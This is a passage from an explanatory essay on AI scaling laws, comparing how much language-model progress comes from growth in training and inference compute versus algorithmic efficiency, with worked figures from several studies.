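The first row refers to total loss and the other two to reducible loss. A curve that levels off above zero looks shallower when researchers fit it without a floor, which probably explains part of the difference. The datasets and tokenizers also differed. Gundlach and colleagues measured the 0.093 on models with at most 29 million parameters. It is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 they quote from *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, but applying it to frontier models means extrapolating a long way.

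In every row, the reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each time compute grows by a constant factor. With an exponent of 0.093 and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the loss falls by 12% a year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a developer instead adds an amount equal to its starting compute every year, the first addition doubles the total and cuts the reducible loss by 6%. The tenth raises the total by a tenth and cuts the loss by less than 1%.

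With fixed methods, steady improvement therefore requires exponentially growing compute. If budgets stayed flat, compute would grow only with the 1.49-fold yearly gain in FLOP per dollar. The reducible loss would then fall by 3.6% a year and take about 19 years to halve, instead of 5.3.

### From loss to useful tasks

A 19% cut in reducible loss could be worth a great deal or very little, depending on how it changes what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, and found that loss there fell in parallel with loss on the training text. But predicting test scores also requires knowing how they relate to loss.

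A test score can't rise above 100%, so it can't keep climbing in a straight line. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = u + v × log C

Here p is the score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and u and v are constants. Suppose the left side starts at −4 and rises by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute. Successive models would then score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The scores jump from 12% to 88% in two steps and gain only 10 points in the next, even though the underlying improvement is steady.

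This pattern bears on a dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Some researchers think nobody can predict these abilities from smaller models. Others attribute the jumps to how people score the tests, or to gaps in scale between the few models tested.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied this question without training any models. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families, each a set of models trained with a similar recipe at different sizes. A single measure of general capability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within each family, that measure rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). This is weaker evidence than it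 looks because many families contain only three to five models.

Using the same approach, Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-curve, which they could predict from small models. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks of many steps. Because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, they based this prediction on its scores on simpler benchmarks. The result shows that different abilities rise together, but it isn't a forecast of ability from compute.

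Predictions are weakest for individual tasks and at the bottom of the S-curve, where a model close to succeeding scores about the same as one far from it. A lower loss improves the average score much more reliably than it improves any particular skill. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

### Reinforcement learning

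The laws so far describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put a growing share of compute into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that a power law fits this stage less reliably than an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

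R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C is now RL compute, C_mid is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and an s of 1 reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% at ten times C_mid. At a hundred times C_mid it is just under 60%, and more compute with the same recipe adds almost nothing.

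*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the evidence for this formula comes from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. It treats raising the ceiling and approaching it faster as separate goals. Model size had the largest effect. One large model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth as much RL compute, so what a developer gets from RL depends partly on what it has already spent on pre-training.

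The ceiling is hard to find. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law, in which the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Both fit the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and most training runs stop well before the ceiling.

The two laws give different predictions about whether more spending will keep improving results. Extrapolation was very reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so a forecast over that range reaches only six months ahead. The 2025 experiments also tested models on new problems of the same kind as those in training, so their curves show how much extra compute improves skill in the trained subjects, but not how well that skill carries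 over to others.

### Compute spent while answering

RL also teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model each time someone asks it a question. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. One showed the effect of more RL compute and the other the effect of more inference compute.

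The philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from increasing inference compute and RL compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the RL compute. He found broadly similar results for later OpenAI models.

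Ord also argues that RL improves performance mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. If he is right, much of the gain from RL depends on spending more on inference for every answer. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but has to pay for inference with each use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this. It agrees that for tasks a model can already solve with enough reasoning, adding inference compute often seems more worthwhile than doing more RL. It questions the factor of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few data points, and better RL methods can change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer recipe produced more than twice the slope of an older one. These are good reasons to treat Ord's number as a rough reading of two charts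 from one company.

Epoch AI also doubts that the burden will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability has fallen very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million for a similar score that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which may exaggerate the trend.

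This decline is catch-up progress that comes from new methods and cheaper chips. It is evidence against Ord's worry that a given capability will stay expensive. It doesn't show that extra compute improves capability more than he thinks when methods stay the same. A user who always wants the newest capability also still pays the high initial price.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, also cautions against reading too much into rising inference bills, since people charge more for larger tasks too. If a model's time horizon and cost per task both double, it is doing a bigger job at the same fraction of the human price. Greenblatt would reserve "inference scaling" for cases where that fraction rises, because such gains run out once the model costs as much as a person.

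He suspects that most progress in 2025 was the cheaper kind, but he illustrated the idea with invented data. Ord replied that the real cost curves of several OpenAI models cross, so the newer model isn't always cheaper for a task of a given length. Greenblatt objected that those curves, which come from METR's tests, show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early, and probably understate what it could do on a small budget. Nobody has yet run the tests that would settle this.

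### More than one kind of compute

In 2020, a researcher could describe the compute behind a model's score with one number, but a reasoning model's score depends on at least three amounts of compute, for pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating the answer. The score rises along a different curve with each, and the amount of one affects how much the others help. In Ord's reading of the o1 chart, longer reasoning alone raised the same model's score by 60 percentage points.

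This complicates any comparison of models by training compute. If newer models reason for longer, a statistician who records only training compute will attribute the extra performance to better methods or to the date. Some of the progress that seems to come with time would then be due to unrecorded spending on compute.

Training compute also predicts loss less accurately than it used to. Small models are cheaper to run, so a developer with many customers has a reason to train one on more text than the Chinchilla balance implies. The resulting loss is higher than a larger model trained on less text would reach with the same training compute.

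Total spending doesn't solve the problem, because companies divide it so differently between R&D and inference. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The ratio was nearly 4 to 1 at MiniMax in the first three quarters of that year, and about 20 to 1 at Z.ai in the first half. Inference spending depends on the number of customers as well as how long the models reason.

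### Moving along a curve and moving to a better one

A scaling law shows how far a developer moves along one curve by spending more. Progress in the field also includes moves to better curves. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) make this distinction in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, where they compare scaling laws with an economic model of AI research. A scaling law applies to one type of model on one task, with an exponent of about 0.05 to 0.15. As the field develops, researchers select, combine and replace many such models.

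Ruan and colleagues found that some model families gained more capability than others from the same training compute, so the curve relating compute to capability can differ substantially between families. Experiments that hold methods fixed measure the slope of each curve well, but they can't show how quickly new methods produce better curves, or whether they would keep doing so if spending stopped growing.

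Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the training method that gave Chinchilla its advantage over Gopher. If the two are compared at equal training compute, that advantage would look like the result of time, because the comparison leaves out the cost of those models.

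## How much of the gain between models is due to compute, and how much to release date?

With enough models, a regression can estimate the effects of compute and release date side by side:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀ C + d × T

Here p is a model's test score as a fraction, C is its training compute and T is its release date in years. The left side is the log-odds of the score, the same quantity as in the S-curves above. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2.

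The coefficient b is the gain from ten times the compute at the same release date, and d is the gain from a release one year later with the same compute. Dividing d by b gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would produce the same gain as one year. If b is 0.8 and d is 0.4, the ratio is 0.5, so the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year.

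To work out how much of the frontier's progress came from compute, we also need to know how fast compute grew. If it grows by g tenfolds a year, the frontier gains b × g + d a year, and compute's share of the gain is

b × g / (b × g + d)

With the numbers above, compute's share of the gain is 58% if compute grows fivefold a year and 80% if it grows a hundredfold. Two studies with the same values of b and d can therefore report very different shares.

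The date term includes the effects of better methods, better data and training aimed at the test. When the compute figures are poor, it also includes some of the effect of compute, because random errors in C make the estimate of b too small.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results on three long-established collections of text from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis needed each model's loss, publication date, parameter count and training data size, which they had for 231 models. They used at most three models from any one paper.

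Because they measured loss instead of test scores, they started from the formula behind Chinchilla and let parameters N and training data D both grow with the date:

N_eff = N × e^(u × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(v × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a base year, and u and v are the rates of improvement. A newer model behaves like a larger model from the base year with more training data. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data (N × D), so the two rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

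Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), so efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Between 2014 and 2023, efficiency at this rate would have grown about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth. The researchers also divided up the fall in predicted loss between pairs of models using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This method attributed 60% to 95% of the fall to compute. Compute's share was 59% between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design) and a 2016 one, and 93%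 between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The researchers found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed by then, and think compute's share most likely rose because developers had begun to increase compute much faster.

The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a reduction in compute even half that large, and some newer methods may help small models only a little. The researchers acknowledge that better algorithms and larger models tended to arrive together. Their data cover only pre-training, which excludes later improvements such as training a model to reason step by step.

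The formula assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, so its estimate of 2.7-fold a year isn't evidence that progress was steady. The result for the transformer suggests that progress was uneven. It alone reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress, although the interval for that estimate runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

### 809 models on one exam

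*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) stud

ies 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, adjusted for lucky guesses. Its regression has the form given above, except that it replaces the continuous date with three release periods and adds a separate term for each major developer. The developer terms are included because companies with more compute may also have better researchers.

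Compute varies enough across the models to test the method fairly, since those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. At equal compute, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for those from the first. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88 orders of magnitude of compute, a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency that all developers shared.

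To see what drove the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period with the best of the last. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% with 10^23.9 FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% with an estimated 10^27.6. Compute thus rose by 3.7 tenfolds, or about 5,000 times. At 0.79 per tenfold, that is worth 2.9 in log-odds:

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
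| Compute (3.7 × 0.79) | +2.9 |
| Shared efficiency gain | +0.7 |
| Difference between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Anything peculiar to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute contributed about four times as much as the shared efficiency gain, and more than the whole improvement. The paper's headline claim is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Those percentages are shares of each model's score, 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. The scores are in log-odds, so the shares depend on where zero is set and are harder to interpret than the breakdown of the gain.

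A second test, of competition mathematics, gave similar results. The shared efficiency gain was larger, at 11-fold, and compute's share of the top score fell slightly, from 75% to 73%.

The release periods don't show a steady rate of progress per year. Models from the middle period scored 0.70 above those from the first, and the last period added nothing further. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that shared progress stopped in 2024, but the 7.5-fold efficiency gain is better evidence of one large improvement than of a constant trend. The 7.5-fold figure is also imprecise, because it is very sensitive to the estimated effect of compute, which has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 per tenfold increase.

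### The choice of first and last model

The shared efficiency gain comes from all 809 models, but the 5,000-fold growth in compute comes from just two. Both are questionable.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the first period and some months before Llama 2 70B. It was much stronger than Llama 2 70B but isn't the starting point, presumably because the data lacked a comparable score for it. Starting from a weaker model exaggerates how much frontier compute grew. Compute rose about 190-fold from Llama 2 70B to the estimate for GPT-4.5, but Henshall's figure for GPT-4 was already 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B used.

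Even that looks high. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that covers models whose developers disclose little. They warn that such estimates are very uncertain. A 190-fold rise in about two years is nearly 14-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, GPT-4.5 would have used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

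The −1.3 in the breakdown is another reason for doubt. According to the published coefficients, Llama 2 70B scored about 0.9 above what the regression predicts for it, and GPT-4.5 about 0.5 below. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, but if the estimate of its compute is too high, the regression's prediction would be too high as well, which would produce the same shortfall.

The researchers repeated the analysis without any estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. The best late model was then DeepSeek V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute still contributed more than the shared gain, but the margin shrank to 1.5 against 0.7. (The printed total for this comparison, 2.5, matches neither the sum of its parts nor the change in the two scores, so the breakdown needs some caution.)

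Applying one slope to every model is also a problem. Among the larger half of the major developers' models (61 models), ten times the compute added only 0.47, and the last period was 0.80 above the first. The efficiency gain for these models was about 51-fold. The frontier models belong to this group, so its slope is arguably the right one for them. But the slope is estimated from few models, and their compute figures are the least reliable, which may have made it too small.

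The table shows compute's share of the gain under each choice. It counts only compute and the shared efficiency gain, not differences between particular developers and models.

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Share with the slope for all models | Share with the slope for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, as published | 5,000-fold | 81% | 68% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, same estimate for GPT-4.5 | 190-fold | 72% | 57% |
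| Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3 | 80-fold | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, at fivefold growth a year | 25-fold | 61% | 45% |

Compute still accounts for a large part of the gain in every row, but the claim that it accounts for nearly all of the gain depends heavily on the two models at the ends.

The share of progress credited to compute also depends on which recent models the data include. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. When they put them back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. GPT-5, which came out after the data end, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4 a capability score of 1.60, GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65.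 The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore about twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, with less growth in training compute.

### An experiment with professionals

Exam scores are an indirect measure of usefulness. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, studied the same question using paid work. He gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their professions that took about 26 minutes each on average, such as analysing a marketing test or correcting a colleague's report. He randomly assigned participants to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work, and another $15 if an expert in their field graded it highly.

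Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. Merali attributed 56% of this to compute and 44% to better algorithms (58% and 42% in the paper's discussion, which is what the arithmetic gives). The division works as follows:

1. A regression of time on the model's release date gives a saving of 8.3% a year.
2. A separate regression of time on training compute gives a saving of about 6% for each tenfold increase.
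3. Compute grew about sixfold a year among these models, or 0.79 of a tenfold increase, which makes 4.8% a year.
4. The remaining 3.5% goes to algorithms.

The effect of compute in the second step is not statistically significant (p is about 0.31). Its 95% interval runs from a saving of 18% per tenfold increase in compute to a loss of 5%, so compute's share of the yearly gain could be anywhere from below zero to above 100%. Merali says the split is uncertain, but an interval this wide means the experiment hardly constrains it.

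The subtraction also has a flaw that better data would not fix, because the second regression leaves out the release date. If the models with more compute were generally newer, its slope includes some of the benefit of better methods. Similarly, fitting Wright's law without a time trend attributes to production any cost changes that had other causes over the same period. Putting both compute and date into one regression would address this, but the published split wasn't calculated that way.

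The two regressions also cover different people. The compute regression includes only people who used AI. The release-date regression also includes the control group, coded as if they had a model from November 2022, so its slope mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. This seems to matter for grades on analytical tasks. Among people who used AI, grades did not rise with the model's compute, but with the control group included, they rose clearly with release date. Grades may depend on release date and not on compute, but it is more likely that the results differ because people with AI did better than people without it.

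Random assignment ensures that the people who used a new model were not, on the whole, faster workers than those who used an old one, so the experiment can measure how much each model helps. It does not separate the effect of compute from that of release date, because developers chose both and usually used more compute for later models. For separating these effects, the sample is closer to 13 models than to 500 people.

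The experiment is more informative about how much of a model's capability carries over to the work of people who use it. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, their grades rose by half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged above 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. Those with the strongest models turned in worse work than the models would have produced alone. Measures of human productivity can therefore miss progress that is clear when the models are tested alone.

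### Measuring the effect of compute within one family

A better way to keep the date out of the compute slope is to estimate the slope from models that share a training recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the formula

capability = k × ln C + q

where k is the effect of compute and q is the quality of a model's methods and data. (Capability is on the paper's original scale, before Epoch AI rescaled it for the ECI.) Within a family, q is the same for every model, so the differences between small and large members give k. With k in hand, the formula gives a value of q for every other model, and the growth of q at the frontier measures progress at fixed compute.

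The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. About 0.30 of that came from q, the gain that would have occurred with no increase in compute, and the remaining 0.25, a little under half, came from compute. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.30/0.168), or about sixfold, a year.

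At this value of k, a gain of 0.25 units a year requires compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which agrees with Epoch AI's direct estimates of four- to fivefold.

The estimate is imprecise because k comes from only twelve models. The three families gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and given their margins of error, the efficiency gain could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold a year. The high end comes from the third family, Llama 3.1. The researchers are suspicious of its low slope but found no good reason to exclude it. Progress at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 capability units a year, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

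They also estimated k from all models at once, ignoring both recipe and date. This gave a higher slope, 0.22, because newer models have both more compute and better methods. With that slope, the estimated efficiency gain at the frontier fell to 2.7-fold a year. The same bias affects the split of the productivity gains, and here it more than halves the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Reasoning models bias the estimate in the opposite direction, because the formula counts the benefit of their inference compute as better methods. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The analysis also assumes that better methods help small and large models equally, but there was too little data to test this.

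### Similar efficiency gains, different shares

The studies of benchmark scores and loss agree better about efficiency than about compute's share. The 7.5-fold gain found by Mertens and colleagues accumulated over about 20 months, measured between the midpoints of the first and last periods, so it amounts to roughly 3.5-fold a year. That lies between the other two estimates. Most of the difference in published shares comes from how much the authors thought compute had grown between the models they compared. The table applies the same growth, fivefold a year, to all three:

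| Study | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share as published | Compute's share at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 60% to 95% | 62% |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | 80% to 90% | 56% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 6-fold | a little under half | 47% |

The estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because each has a wide interval and the studies cover different years and tests. If we used the ends of the published ranges, the last column would run from 47% to 73% in the first row and from 29% to 100% in the third. Still, the central estimates all attribute a substantial part of the gain to compute and a substantial part to release date. A forecaster who used only one of the two would leave out a variable that helped predict past scores.

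It doesn't follow that the frontier would keep half its pace on a flat budget, since research spending also rose over these years.

### Why catch-up looks so much faster

Some estimates of efficiency gains are much higher than these. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of many scores on an index of benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. The resulting estimates have a weighted average of about 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. The paper's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

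One objection is that the first model to reach a score may be unusually inefficient. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first in the data to pass one of the thresholds. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed it with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. When progress is measured from Grok 3 or Meta's very large Llama 3.1 405B, the compute needed to match their scores can fall quickly because it starts so high.

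The objection is right in principle but explains only a small part of the result. When the author removed both models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The rate also depends heavily on the chosen score, which is a bigger concern. It was about twofold a year at one threshold and about 30,000-fold at another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a similar method as a check and got a median of tenfold, with results from twofold to 400-fold, but presents this as less reliable than its main estimate.

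A better reason to expect catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier is that catch-up is always measured from the model that reached a score with the least compute, while a regression measures the average. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the least compute that reached a score of about 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, these are rates of about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, compared with a shared gain of 3.5-fold from the same models.

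In the 50-fold case, the shared efficiency gain contributed 0.7 in log-odds and the difference between the two developers contributed 0.8, so more than half of the reduction in compute came from comparing an ordinary developer with a very efficient one. Even within a company, after allowing for release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Anyone looking for the model that needed the least compute will find such outliers, along with any models whose compute estimates are too low. As developers release more models each year, the lowest compute requirement among them will tend to fall even if methods stay the same.

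Later developers can also train a small model on the answers of an existing large one, and the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute used for the large model. The small model can then make up for its size by reasoning at length, which uses more compute that the count leaves out. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, beat it in reasoning mode with about a tenth of the training compute. Before the training that teaches them to follow instructions and reason, the two models were about equal, so the saving in training compute was still large, but the overall improvement was smaller.

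The catch-up rates are the right figures for predicting how soon a small company could match today's best model. But a developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, and can't choose its methods by looking back at several hundred models to see which needed the least compute. If a forecaster used the 16- to 60-fold rates in the formula for the frontier, with compute growing fivefold a year, compute's share would drop to between 28% and 37%. Much of the progress credited to release date would then come from following other developers.

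## Is the part credited to time really independent of scale?

The date term in the regressions is a residual, the gain that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to economists' measure of technological progress, which is the growth in output that remains after accounting for labour and capital. The usual formula, in which capability depends on effective compute (A × C), implies that a better method multiplies every model's effective compute by the same factor, whatever the model's size. If better methods help large models more than small ones, measured efficiency will rise as compute grows, even in years when methods don't improve.

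### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in the history of language models. They measured each new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. Most earlier research treats the gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues defined it as a function f of compute. If a model needs compute C with the old method, it needs C / f(C) with the new one.

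An improvement is scale-independent if f is the same at every scale, so that a method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP also halves it at 10^25. It is scale-dependent if f grows with C. A method might then cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 500 at 10^25, and a researcher who tried it only on small models would greatly underestimate it.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that undo one innovation at a time in a working model. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute each altered version needed to reach the same loss:

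| Innovation | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17-fold |
| A different learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05-fold |

The combined gains were smaller than the separate results predicted. For four of the changes, those results predicted a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but undoing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. The researchers suggest that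 parts designed together work better together, much as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

Estimates from other research suggest further gains of about 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers. These bring the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000-fold for the same years, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

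### Where the missing gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore raised the exponent by about a third, while the small changes made since 2017 hardly altered it.

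With these exponents, if a transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match it. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. On the fitted curves, the advantage is about 6-fold for a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP and about 15-fold for one trained with 10^16.

The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and data, which matters more as budgets rise. The researchers calculated its value from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula instead of training models, and got about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24.

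They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of 2023:

| Source | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the logarithm of the gain from 2012 to 2023. By this estimate, efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, and the total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues estimated. The difference could come from data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, has said they do not claim that data must account for the difference, or that data explain improvements in capability more broadly.

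The total has changed between versions. Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930-fold for the same period in their abstract for a 2026 conference, about twice the current figure. The share attributed to the two scale-dependent changes has been more stable. That abstract gave close to 90%, and a summary of the first version by the researchers' laboratory, MIT FutureTech, gave 91% for a 2025 budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

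### Compute growth that looks like new ideas

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all these improvements together could give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of Moore's law in hardware. On a logarithmic scale, 20-fold is 37% of the 3,360-fold gain. The other 63% appeared only because developers trained much larger models.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar calculation from the first version's figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the growing frontier of compute (doubling about every 7 months), but 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

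A regression can easily misattribute the effect of scale to time. Suppose it fits one slope to both LSTMs and transformers, but the true slope for transformers is steeper. The largest transformers will then perform better than the regression predicts. Because they are also mostly the newest, the regression attributes their extra performance to the date. On this basis, the researchers claim that compute, rather than time, may explain most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

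A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay about the paper, objected that the data of Ho and colleagues include many models from after 2018, of different dates and sizes. If newer models had been no better than older ones with the same compute, the regression should have shown no progress. This argument is right in principle, but the commenter acknowledged that date and compute are so closely correlated in those data that the results are very noisy.

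Benchmark studies have the same weakness. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that better methods add the same amount of capability at every level of training compute. An appendix considers the possibility that better methods instead increase the capability gained from each increase in compute, so that larger training runs benefit more. Testing this would require frontier models at very different scales, and the researchers left it for later work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats a rise in the exponent as a multiplier on one of the growth rates already in its model, not as a new source of growth.

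The scale-dependent gain needed both the transformer and more compute, so it would still be wrong to credit all of it to compute. Without the transformer, the extra compute would have gone into LSTMs and produced a much smaller gain. No regression can divide the gain between the two in a uniquely correct way. But a forecaster can't treat them as interchangeable, because if compute stops growing, the advantage of methods already in use stops growing too.

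New methods could still produce large gains on a flat budget. A developer who had trained LSTMs until 2023 and then switched to transformers would have got the 352-fold gain at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because they expected compute to grow. If compute were limited for a long time, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. We can't tell from the history measured so far how well that would work.

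### The choice of reference

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that all use the same methods, including mixture of experts, but are trained with more compute each year.

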